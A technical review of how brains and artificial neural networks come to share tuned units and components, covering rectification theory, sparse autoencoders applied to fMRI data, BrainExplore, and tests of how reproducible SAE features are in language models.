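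Artificial neural networks also develop units selective for particular categories, although faces, places and food have no biological importance for them. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, therefore question whether biological importance explains why brains favour these axes. They propose that privileged axes make a task easier for a system whose units have nonlinear responses.

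To test this, they trained 180 networks to sort small images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten categories. They used two architectures, AlexNet and a smaller network called MyrtleCNN. While each network learned the task, a second objective pushed one of its layers either towards or away from the axes of the same layer in a reference network. After 20 passes through the training images, the networks pushed towards the reference were significantly more accurate than those pushed away for every layer tested, and the gap was larger for deeper layers.

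Because this is an experiment rather than a correlation, it is more informative than finding similar axes in finished networks, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the axes. The measure of alignment considered the whole population of units as well as individual ones, so pushing a network away from the reference may also have removed useful information. Pushing a network towards a reference that already performs the task is also a kind of teaching. A better control would be to align some networks with a rotated copy of the reference, which contains the same information on different axes. If the axes matter, those networks should do worse than networks aligned with the original.

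### Why rectified units could favour particular axes

The nonlinear response Srivastava and colleagues mean is rectification, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative inputs to zero. Neurons do something similar, since they cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. A network rectifies each unit separately, so the effect depends on the choice of axes. If two units receive the inputs (1, −1), rectification gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which rectification leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead.

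*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides experimental support. It introduced activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output) that favoured directions other than the usual unit axes, and after training, the networks' activity clustered around those new directions. However, having preferred axes does not guarantee that each unit will represent one meaningful thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes such axes as an incentive for features to align with units and shows that features often don't align with them.

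Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, developed a mathematical argument that hard tasks should lead different networks to the same axes. They started from an earlier idea that a harder task has fewer possible solutions, so any two solutions are likely to resemble each other. Each layer in their networks has the form

z_next = W max(z, 0) + b

where z holds the inputs to the units, max(z, 0) rectifies each one, and W and b are the weights and offsets of the next layer.

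A unit contributes nothing to the next layer while its input is below zero, and its contribution grows steadily as its input rises above zero. If an image changes gradually so that the unit's input rises through zero, the next layer's activity therefore bends at that point. A linear mapping can stretch or rotate this bend, but it cannot remove it or move it to a different image. So if a linear mapping turns one network's next layer into another's, both layers must bend at the same images. The second network's layer can bend only where the input to one of that network's own units crosses zero, so the second network must have a unit whose input crosses zero at the same images. If the two networks' inputs z are also linearly related, the two units must have the same tuning, apart from a scaling factor.

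The proof applies only to units whose bend affects the task. If any network of a given design needs at least m such units in a layer of d units to solve the task, then

share of matching axes ≥ m/d

Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of how hard the task is. In a layer of 100 units, a task that needs 80 of them guarantees that at least 80 percent of the axes match, while an easy task that needs five guarantees at least 5 percent.

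This result assumes that the networks already agree up to a linear mapping in two successive layers. A further theorem requires such agreement only at the final layer and shows that the axes must then match in earlier layers too. It assumes that the networks are minimal (roughly, that no unit in a layer is redundant), and it has exceptions for a vanishingly small set of parameter values. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody has established whether brains and trained networks are minimal, or whether learning avoids the exceptions. They conclude that brains and networks probably inevitably converge when they are minimal solutions to hard tasks, but it isn't obvious that either a large network or a brain is a minimal solution.

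The SCA results are compatible with the theorem. AlexNet predicted lateral responses as well as it predicted ventral ones without sharing the lateral components, but the theorem requires almost complete linear agreement, and prediction scores of around 0.2 are far below that. The mismatch could even support the theory's general idea, since the lateral pathway probably performs different tasks from AlexNet and, if so, should have different axes.

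Some researchers doubt that individual units are the right place to look. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) tracked the principal components of ResNet-50 networks during training on ImageNet. The components with the most variance had almost finished forming after one pass through the images, while some of the smaller ones were still changing near the end of training. Individual units showed no such order. They concluded that principal components are the natural basis for understanding how these networks learn and represent images.

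This result is useful for studying learning, but it doesn't show that the tuning of units is arbitrary. Units could all develop at the same pace and still end up with the same tuning in every network. Because PCA is insensitive to rotation, we also can't tell from the order in which its components appear whether the network favours some axes over others.

### Predicting the six auditory components

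The best-known test of this question for sound used the six components from 2015. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) collected nine publicly available audio networks and trained ten more. They played the 165 sounds to each network and averaged each unit's activity over time. For each component, they fit a weighted sum of the units to the component's responses to 83 of the sounds, then used that sum to predict the component's responses to the other 82.

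The best overall network had learned to recognize words, speakers and background sounds at the same time. It explained between 61 and 88 percent of the variance in the responses, depending on the component. The researchers could not correct these figures for noise in the components, so some of the remaining variance is probably noise.

A network could predict the speech component well by assigning a high response to all speech and a low response to everything else. Tuckute and colleagues therefore looked at differences within each category. The network explained 52 percent of the variance among speech sounds in the speech component, and 54 percent of the variance among pieces of music in the music component. A model given only the category labels would explain none of this variance. The components must therefore respond to graded properties of speech and music that the network also represents.

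As a control, the researchers shuffled the network's learned parameters within each stage, which preserved the architecture but destroyed what the network had learned. Predictions became much worse for pitch, speech and music, but not for the two frequency components, probably because any network of this kind receives sound already divided into frequencies. A second control, a standard filter model of hearing, predicted all six components better than the shuffled network but worse than the trained one. Learning therefore matters most for the components that simple acoustic features explain least well.

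About half of the trained public networks predicted voxel responses better than the filter model, but some that performed their own tasks well did substantially worse. Networks trained to recognize speech in background noise matched the brain better than those trained on speech in quiet. The training task also affected how well networks predicted the pitch, speech and music responses.

These predictions are all linear, so they have the same rotation problem as in vision. A weighted sum of units can reproduce the music component even if the network has no unit or component for music. The best network had also learned sound labels that included musical instruments and genres, so its success with the music component is less surprising. Tuckute and colleagues also caution that accurate predictions don't necessarily mean that a network and the brain use the same features, as experiments with matched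 synthetic sounds had shown for the filter model in 2018.

Khosla and colleagues later extended the test for privileged axes to hearing, and de Varda and colleagues report that the test found such axes in both audio networks and auditory cortex. This comes closer to showing that the networks and the cortex share particular kinds of tuning, but the test matches individual units rather than factorizing a network to find a music component.

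### What produces the shared components?

The simplest explanation is that brains and networks learn from similar images. Faces look more like one another than like landscapes, so any system that groups images by appearance is likely to separate the two. Marvi and colleagues favour this explanation for the ventral pathway, and the self-supervised networks support it because they developed similar components without category labels. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* is also consistent with it, having found that the dimensions that recur most across networks are also the most similar to those in the human brain. That study used linear regression, so it shows that the systems share information but not that they share axes.

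The clusters of similar pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset may also have contributed, because any system that represents visual similarity well could turn them into components. But the clusters cannot be the whole explanation, since the untrained network produced different components from the same images.

Rectification explains why a system would favour the axes of its units, but not what those axes represent. A rectified unit could respond to faces alone, or just as easily to both faces and cars. The images and the task must determine which. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and Yamins and Nayebi's argument needs both, because the units provide the nonlinearities and the task determines how many of them the network must use.

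Networks also weaken the claim that categories need biological importance to become components, because a face component can develop in a network that has no social interactions. The component may develop differently in people, whose brains may have evolved a predisposition to form it. Importance may also affect networks indirectly, because people photograph what matters to them and networks are trained on those photographs.

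These shared influences are not enough to give networks and cortex the same components. The clearest evidence is that the trained networks had components for various animals, while the 2022 study found none in the ventral pathway. ImageNet has hundreds of animal categories, many of them dog breeds, so a network trained on it gets far more training in telling animals apart than most people do.

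## Sparse autoencoders applied to brain responses

The studies of visual cortex described so far found at most 20 consistent components in a region, and people had to name the components by looking at the images. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that can learn thousands of components. Researchers use SAEs to interpret AI models, whose units often respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers have now trained SAEs on fMRI responses, while others train an SAE on an AI model's activity and then look for voxels whose responses follow the learned features.

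### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of responses that one image produces in V voxels. The first half of the network, the encoder, converts it into K activations, one for each component:

z = ReLU(Fx + b)

F is a table of weights, b holds one offset per component, and ReLU is the rectification described earlier, which sets negative values to zero. The second half, the decoder, uses the activations to rebuild the voxel responses:

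x̂ = Gz

Training adjusts F, b and G over many images to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_k

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds λ for every unit of activation. If a component's decoder weights have length 1 and don't overlap with any other component's, and it matches the response pattern with strength a, its best activation is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a match of 3 becomes an activation of 2.5, and a match of 0.4 becomes zero. The penalty therefore leaves most components inactive for any given image.

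Over many images, this is the same factorization, D ≈ RW. A component's activations form its response profile, and its column of G holds its voxel weights. The 2022 food study used NMF with 20 components for thousands of voxels, but an SAE usually has more components than voxels. A good fit then means very little, because the SAE could copy the data by using two components per voxel, one for positive responses and one for negative. The penalty discourages copying because it grows with total activation. If every component's weight vector has length 1, a component spread evenly over 100 voxels needs an activation of 10 to produce a response of 1 in each voxel, while 100 single-voxel components need a total activation of 100.

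An SAE's voxel weights can also be negative, unlike those in NMF. The SAE computes activations directly from voxel responses, so researchers can apply it to a new scan without fitting the components again. It penalizes only the activations, whereas the Bayesian NMF in the food study penalized both profiles and weights.

That last difference matters because penalizing total activation can favor false components. In the earlier example with three sounds, again with weight lists of length 1, the total activation is about 3.4 for the two real populations and 2.9 for the false pair of music and speech components. The false pair has the lower total because it gives each sound its own component. With enough components, giving each distinct kind of picture its own component always produces the lowest total activation of any exact description. An SAE could therefore turn clusters of similar photographs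 into components even if the brain combines more general features.

### BrainExplore

In December 2025, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues introduced BrainExplore, an automated system for finding and naming patterns in fMRI responses. It analyzes 19 visual regions, from early visual cortex to the face, body, scene and word areas, separately in each of the Natural Scenes Dataset's eight participants. The researchers compared sparse autoencoders with PCA, NMF, ICA and single voxels.

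Ten thousand noisy responses per person are not many for training thousands of components, so the researchers added about 120,000 responses that an encoding model predicted for other images. Because predictions for noisy voxels tend to stay near zero, measured and predicted responses have different distributions. The researchers therefore trained a separate SAE encoder for each kind of data but a single decoder, which gives both the same voxel weights.

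Labelling a pattern begins with the 16 images that excite it most. A vision-language model writes a detailed caption for each image. A language model then reads the captions and suggests 3 to 12 things that at least half of the images share. The researchers separated these steps because vision-language models often failed to identify what several images had in common.

Repeating this for every pattern would cost too much, so the researchers collected the suggestions into a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts. A smaller vision-language model judged whether each image clearly showed each concept, and checked every positive answer a second time. A new pattern then needs no new captions. Its alignment score with a concept is

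score = (share of top images that show the concept) × (correction for rarity)

The top images are the 0.2 percent that produce the strongest responses, or about 20 out of 10,000. The correction can up to double a rare concept's score, so such a concept could score 0.5 when only a quarter of the top images show it. When predicted data are included, the final score is the average of the scores from the measured and predicted responses. The researchers used half the images to pair concepts with patterns and the other half to score the pairs, which prevents lucky matches from inflating the results.

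The table shows how many concepts scored above 0.5 with at least one pattern, averaged over the eight people.

| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 104.6 | 218.9 |
| Single voxels | 42.1 | 86.5 |
| PCA | 20.4 | 78.5 |
| NMF | 19.2 | 61.5 |
| ICA | 11.8 | 207.0 |

Combining SAE and ICA patterns brought the number of patterns with predicted responses to 250. Those in the extrastriate body area included patterns for surfing, soccer, tennis, jumping, brushing teeth and hands. The parahippocampal place area had separate patterns for landscapes, commercial buildings and stone architecture. SAE patterns tended to occupy compact patches of cortex, although the network received no voxel positions.

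The researchers describe thousands of interpretable patterns, but many share a label. One SAE configuration produced about 9,000 patterns scoring above 0.5, yet the SAEs matched only 262 concepts even in the person with the best results.

### Why single voxels did so well

On measured data, single voxels matched about twice as many concepts as PCA or NMF and more than three times as many as ICA, even though these methods are meant to separate signals that voxels mix together. One reason may be that the search keeps the best pattern for each concept, and thousands of voxels offer more chances of a match than a smaller set of components.

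Size doesn't fully explain the SAE's success, however. An SAE with half as many components as voxels matched 22 percent of the concepts, and one with four components per voxel matched 25 percent. Removing the sparsity penalty from the larger SAE reduced the share it matched to 18 percent.

The alignment score also depends little on purity, because it uses only the strongest responses. If food-selective neurons supply just over half of a voxel's response, its top 20 photographs may still all show food, and the voxel would then score as well as a pure food component. The 2022 study found an advantage for the food component over its voxels when comparing responses to all 515 shared images, so the two results are compatible. BrainExplore also counts patterns found in one person, whereas the five ventral components had to recur across people.

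### What the predicted responses contribute

ICA went from the worst method to nearly the best once the researchers added predicted responses. A model predicts these responses from the image alone, so they can contain only distinctions that the model makes, and the categories ICA found may be the model's rather than the brain's.

One of the researchers' control analyses helps to separate two effects. They trained every method on both kinds of data, then chose the top images using measured responses alone. These are the percentages of concepts matched in the first participant:

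| Method | Trained and scored on measured data | Trained on both, scored on measured data | Trained and scored on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 6.2 | 8.2 | 17.4 |
| Single voxels | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| PCA | 2.4 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| NMF | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| ICA | 0.8 | 10.0 | 18.3 |

Single voxels need no training, so their first two figures should be the same. The gap between them suggests that differences of about one percentage point mean little. ICA's rise from 0.8 to 10.0 percent is much larger, and it shows that patterns learned with the help of predicted responses also pick out coherent sets of images in real brain responses. ICA did slightly better than the SAE on this comparison. Most of the SAE's gain came from scoring it on predicted responses, which lack scanner noise and cover many more images.

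So the concepts at least partly reflect the measured responses, but the control can't show that the brain represents them along the same axes. Because of the rotation ambiguity, many sets of components describe the same responses, and the predicted data, which outnumber the measured data by 12 to 1, may determine which set ICA finds. If the encoding model separates surfing from tennis along two directions, ICA could find those directions. Measured responses would follow them as long as the region carries enough information to distinguish the two sports, even if its neurons represent water, posture and open space instead.

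### Agreement between people

To test whether the same concepts recur in the same region across people, the researchers took groups of two, four or eight and divided the number of concepts found in every member by the number found in at least one. For a baseline, they assigned regions to people at random, so one person's face area might be compared with another's scene area. Asterisks mark overlaps significantly above this baseline (p < 0.05).

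| Region | Two people | Four people | Eight people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrastriate body area | 0.84* | 0.72* | 0.61* |
| Occipital place area | 0.80* | 0.66* | 0.55* |
| Fusiform body area | 0.76 | 0.60* | 0.48* |
| Parahippocampal place area | 0.75 | 0.58* | 0.44* |
| Fusiform face area | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.42* |
| Occipital word form area | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.38* |
| Visual word form area | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
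| Occipital face area | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Retrosplenial cortex | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The last three regions never differed significantly from the baseline. Their overlaps are still fairly high, but the analysis could not show that the concepts people shared were specific to each region. Concepts such as "people" may match some pattern almost anywhere in visual cortex. The evidence for region-specific concepts is strongest in the extrastriate body area and the occipital place area. Even there, some of the agreement could arise because the same kind of image features shaped everyone's predicted responses.

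The researchers acknowledge that the automatic labels can be wrong, and that confirming the new patterns will require targeted neuroscience experiments.

### Testing labels with edited images

Labeling based on top images can confuse a concept with whatever usually accompanies it, as the food component showed. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) automated a test for this in *From Activation to Specificity*, a follow-up by largely the same team. For each of 260 concepts, they generated pictures that showed it, pictures of related things, and edited versions of the first set with the concept removed. For text, for example, an edit might replace the words on a sign with shapes and leave everything else unchanged. An encoding model then predicted each voxel's response to each picture.

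Golbari and colleagues applied the test to voxels chosen by an earlier method, MindSimulator, which selects voxels predicted to respond strongly to pictures of a concept. In the first participant, 73.4 percent of the regions it found were not specific to their concept. A region identified for surfing, for instance, probably responded to water, people or posture. When they chose voxels for their specificity instead, the proportion of false positives fell to 23 percent on new images.

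This test was very strict because it compared a voxel's average response to the concept with its average response to the ten most effective related images, out of about 80 to 100. If responses to those images follow a bell curve, the top ten average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a voxel with a real but moderate preference would fail. Most of the responses were also predicted, not measured. The study did not test BrainExplore's patterns, but they are open to the same error because their score also depends on what the most effective images contain. The surfing pattern would be a good one to test first.

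### Dictionaries learned from language models

The alternative is to learn the dictionary from an AI model, which can supply almost unlimited noise-free data, and then find how each feature relates to each voxel. Alicia Zeng and Jack Gallant did this for language in *Disentangling Superpositions* (2025). Encoding models often use word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. An embedding can represent more concepts than it has numbers by giving concepts overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

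Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, with time at (1, 0), space at (0, 1) and number at (0.71, 0.71). A phrase about time and space, each with a strength of 0.71, has the same embedding as a phrase about number. If a voxel's regression weights are (1, 1), they don't show whether it responds to number or to both time and space. Zeng and Gallant converted the embeddings into a longer list of sparse, non-negative "concept atoms", so that each concept had its own weight. Their model predicted fMRI responses to stories as well as dense embeddings did, and it separated overlapping maps of time, space and number. In the two-dimensional example, sparsity would favour "number" because it needs one active concept instead of two. This is a sensible guess about the phrase, but it is made without using the brain data.

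In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used features that take context into account. They passed the internal activity of Gemma 2, a language model from Google, through an existing SAE with about 32,000 features. Eight people had listened to 200 sentences in the scanner, three times each. For each voxel, a regression selected an average of about 18 features, which predicted the voxel's response nearly as well as the model's full activity did and better than Zeng and Gallant's features did.

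The regression often selected the same features in different people. In voxels that earlier work had linked to abstract meaning, a feature for scenery lowered the predicted response in 156 of 160 cases. But all eight people heard the same 200 sentences, and with 32,000 candidate features, some will resemble the true cause in those sentences by chance. The regression could then select the same wrong feature for everyone. Lepori and colleagues repeated some of their regional comparisons with other sentences and stories, but the labels of individual features need the same kind of test.

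They also found a group of voxels tuned to people, relationships and pronouns that two earlier principal components had not captured. In the five participants with enough of these voxels to analyse, 80 percent of the voxels lay in a part of the left temporoparietal junction linked to thinking about other people's minds. The search used no anatomical information, so their location is good evidence for the label. The other three participants did not clearly show the pattern.

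### Dictionaries learned from vision models

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained an SAE on each layer of six vision networks. Their method, SAE-BrainMap, matches each NSD voxel to the SAE feature whose activity across images is most similar to its own. The highest similarity for any voxel was 0.76, but the average across voxels was only 0.24. Because the researchers standardized both sets of responses, this similarity works like a correlation, so 0.24 corresponds to about 6 percent of the variation in a voxel's responses, though some of a voxel's variation is noise.

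With about 9,000 images, searching many thousands of features should produce a best match of only about 0.05 by chance, so the average result is weak but real. The features that best matched face, body, scene, word and food areas also had top images that fit those categories. However, Mao and colleagues left out the ReLU when they compared features with voxels, so each feature was just a weighted sum of the network's original units. Sparsity had influenced which sums were available, but the activity they matched to the brain was not sparse.

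Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can improve predictions of brain responses. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* found that replacing a vision network's units with SAE features typically raised the network's linear alignment with those responses.

Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) proposed an alternative to the standard SAE in *Prototypes of the Mind*. They started with DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and described each of 64 patches of an image as a mixture of 1,000 learned visual patterns, or prototypes. Only the 128 best-matching prototypes can contribute to a patch. The network uses these mixtures to predict DINOv3's features for the next patch rather than reconstruct the same one. Predicting the next patch encourages the network to learn how parts of a scene fit together. A linear model then combines the patches using learned weights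 and predicts each voxel's response from the prototypes.

Across eight visual areas, the prototype network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.394 with measured responses, compared with 0.338 for a linear model using DINOv3's original features. Chen and colleagues state that the prototypes also predict brain responses better than an SAE trained on DINOv3, but their tables of prediction scores do not include the SAE. They compare the top images from the two methods for three brain areas. In the occipital face area, the top images for the most predictive SAE features mixed faces with text, while those for the prototypes were mostly close-up faces. This favours the prototypes for labelling, although it is a visual comparison of a few features. The prototype network also has extra layers that combine information across the image, so the better predictions may not come from the prototypes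 themselves.

Chen and colleagues caution that the prototypes do not necessarily correspond to anything the brain implements, but their method offers a way to design the targeted experiments that BrainExplore's patterns also need. They trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from prototype activations, then changed selected prototypes. Removing the face prototypes erased faces and left most of the scene intact. Strengthening them added eyes and mouths to objects and changed the predicted response of face areas by 81 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for randomly chosen prototypes. The same encoding model selected the prototypes and predicted the responses, so the next step is to show the altered pictures to people in a scanner.

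## What the brain studies suggest about finding features in AI models

AI researchers mostly train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to explain a model, without using brain data. This approach, known as dictionary learning, draws heavily on neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs to sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used in 1996 to explain the tuning of cells in visual cortex.

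Most of the checks neuroscientists applied to their components have counterparts for AI models. These counterparts are easier to run because researchers can record every unit of a network exactly and change any of them. So far, the results have been less reassuring than those for the brain.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for units that respond to several unrelated things is superposition. A layer with d units has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If feature j has direction f_j and strength a_j, the layer's activity is

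x = Σ a_j f_j

A later layer can estimate the strength of feature i by projecting the activity onto that feature's direction:

f_i · x = a_i + Σ a_j (f_i · f_j)

where the sum covers every feature except i. This sum is interference. For random directions of length 1, each product f_i · f_j is typically about 1/√d in size, so if k features are active at strength 1, the interference is about √((k − 1)/d). In a layer of 768 units with 34 active features, it is about 0.21, which is small enough to tell most active features from inactive ones. With 16,000 features active at once, it would be about 4.6. Superposition therefore works only if each input activates few features, and SAEs rely on the same assumption to undo it.

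*Toy Models of Superposition* set out this account in 2022, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied an SAE to a one-layer language model in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies of small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and that later work scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and then verify, for example, that the model would never lie. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that this hope seems to assume that a network has one correct decomposition and that an SAE will find it.

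### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In both fields, researchers approximate a table of responses as the product of two other tables, use an extra assumption to choose among factorizations that fit equally well, and name the components afterwards. But voxels and network units mix signals for different reasons. A voxel mixes neural populations because the scanner averages over them. The neurons remain separate in the tissue, and the rest of the brain never receives the voxel's average. In a network, any mixture is part of the computation, and the next layer receives it as input. Finer measurements can confirm a component in the brain, as electrode recordings did for music, but a network has nothing finer than its units to measure.

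The number of components also differs. The 2015 sound study used 6 components for 11,065 voxels, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for a layer of Gemma 2 with 2,304 units. Because they had fewer components than voxels, Norman-Haignere and colleagues could use least squares to get a single answer for how the components responded to each new sound. When there are more features than units, infinitely many combinations of features produce the same activity, even if every feature's true direction is known, so researchers would need the sparsity assumption again for each new input.

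Finally, the auditory ICA and SAEs apply sparsity in different places. The ICA favored components whose weights were distributed far from a bell curve, which in practice meant large weights in a small share of voxels, but it put no limit on how many sounds could activate a component. An SAE limits how many features each input activates but lets a feature involve any number of units. Under superposition most features involve many units, so the assumption behind the auditory analysis would probably fail in a language model. As the example with populations M and P showed, counting zeros in the weights can lead to different components than counting zeros in the profiles.

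### Other people and other random seeds

Much of the evidence for the brain components was that similar ones appeared in different people. The closest test in AI is to retrain an SAE with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same text in the same order.

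The researchers paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

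These figures are more troubling than similar disagreement between people would be, because people have different brains, while the SAEs decomposed the same model and their disagreement came entirely from their training. The 50 random restarts in the food study are a closer comparison. Khosla and colleagues discarded any profile from those runs that had no close match in other runs. A study that reports the features of a single SAE omits this check.

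A feature can be easy to describe without being repeatable. One of the Pythia SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. SAEs with larger dictionaries overlapped less, SAEs trained for longer overlapped more, and SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of features active.

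Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more hopeful account. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and used the decoder weights alone to calculate how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75 percent, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active about 0.18 percent of the time, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

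The unstable features also spanned much the same region of activity space in each run, which suggests that the runs differed in the axes they found within it. This is another case of the rotation ambiguity. In a three-dimensional region, for example, a direction equally far from three perpendicular axes has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as unmatched even if both runs had found the same region.

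The researchers then built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. This approach resembles the consensus procedure in the food study and seems a sensible default. Its drawback for safety work is that it can exclude rarely active features, which may still matter a lot when they are active.

More data also improves repeatability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives the results for Gemma 2 and defines a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose do. A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, while the ReLU SAE uses an L1 penalty.

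| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner both times | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner both times | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 million tokens, so a good fit is weak evidence that the features will recur. The table may even overstate how often they do. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights.

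The researchers also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as the data grow, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features. If they don't, training on more text won't make the SAEs converge, just as longer scans can't resolve the rotation ambiguity in voxels.

### Random networks as a control

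In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of voxels it tested, so it found voxels that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI research has a similar problem, since SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

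In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. A language model described a sample of the features and then used each description to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced the input for every word with fresh random numbers.

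A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activity, so an SAE can find features for individual words, and a language model can easily describe those features. But Heap and colleagues found that the words activating each feature became more varied in deeper layers only in trained networks, as one would expect if the features there became more abstract.

The equivalent controls gave clearer results in the studies of sensory cortex. Early visual cortex had no food component, an untrained AlexNet had components for simple visual features, and shuffling an audio network's parameters made it much worse at predicting the speech and music components. One reason is that those controls tested for a particular kind of content. Heap and colleagues' scores measured only how easy a feature was to describe, so a feature for one common word could score well.

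Korznikov and colleagues used a real language model but made part of the SAE random. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at their random starting values. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, and in a third they let each decoder direction move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These are the scores they reported:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
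|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept in single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This shows that the standard tests can't establish whether an SAE has found a model's real features, but trained SAEs may still learn something. The version with slightly movable directions leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting value.

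### Planted features and known brain areas

Known areas for faces, scenes, bodies and words served as a positive control in the food study. Language models have no equivalent set of agreed features, so researchers plant features in artificial data and check whether an SAE recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues gave 3,200 features random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity.

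A small change in how an SAE imposes sparsity can greatly affect how many features it recovers. When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number over a batch, recovered only three features, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance.

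The researchers then let the features vary in frequency from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, which is more like real text. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. The SAEs could explain this much variance while missing most of the features partly because, with this range of frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all the activity.

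This was a harsh test, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce interference of about 0.44. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is less crowded, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time, which gives the interference of 0.21 mentioned above. Some of its features are correlated, and others are arranged in hierarchies, so that a feature for "dog" could be active only if the one for "animal" was.

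No type of SAE was perfect, even though the researchers scored each one only on as many features as it could represent. The type that best matched the planted features reconstructed the data poorly. Another type reconstructed the data well by using the interference between features, without learning the features. Voxel decompositions with too many components can fail in a similar way by fitting scanner noise.

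The positive control was easier to pass in the brain because the face and scene areas respond strongly enough to show up in a simple contrast. Recovering these areas doesn't show that a decomposition would also recover weak or rare selectivity, and the artificial data suggest that an SAE often would not.

### Important features that are hard to see

A decomposition may miss a feature because it is rare, but also because it accounts for little of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) describes a small network that learned to make two independent yes-or-no judgements about its input, one based on a simple linear rule and the other on a highly nonlinear one. The network made both judgements perfectly on new inputs, and its final layer used both in the same way. Yet the simple feature accounted for more than half of the variance in the layer before the output, and the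 complex one for only about 5 percent.

The gap exists partly because networks usually learn simple features first. It narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the complex feature first. The gap also exists because networks can compute a nonlinear rule in several ways, and these spread the information over more dimensions.

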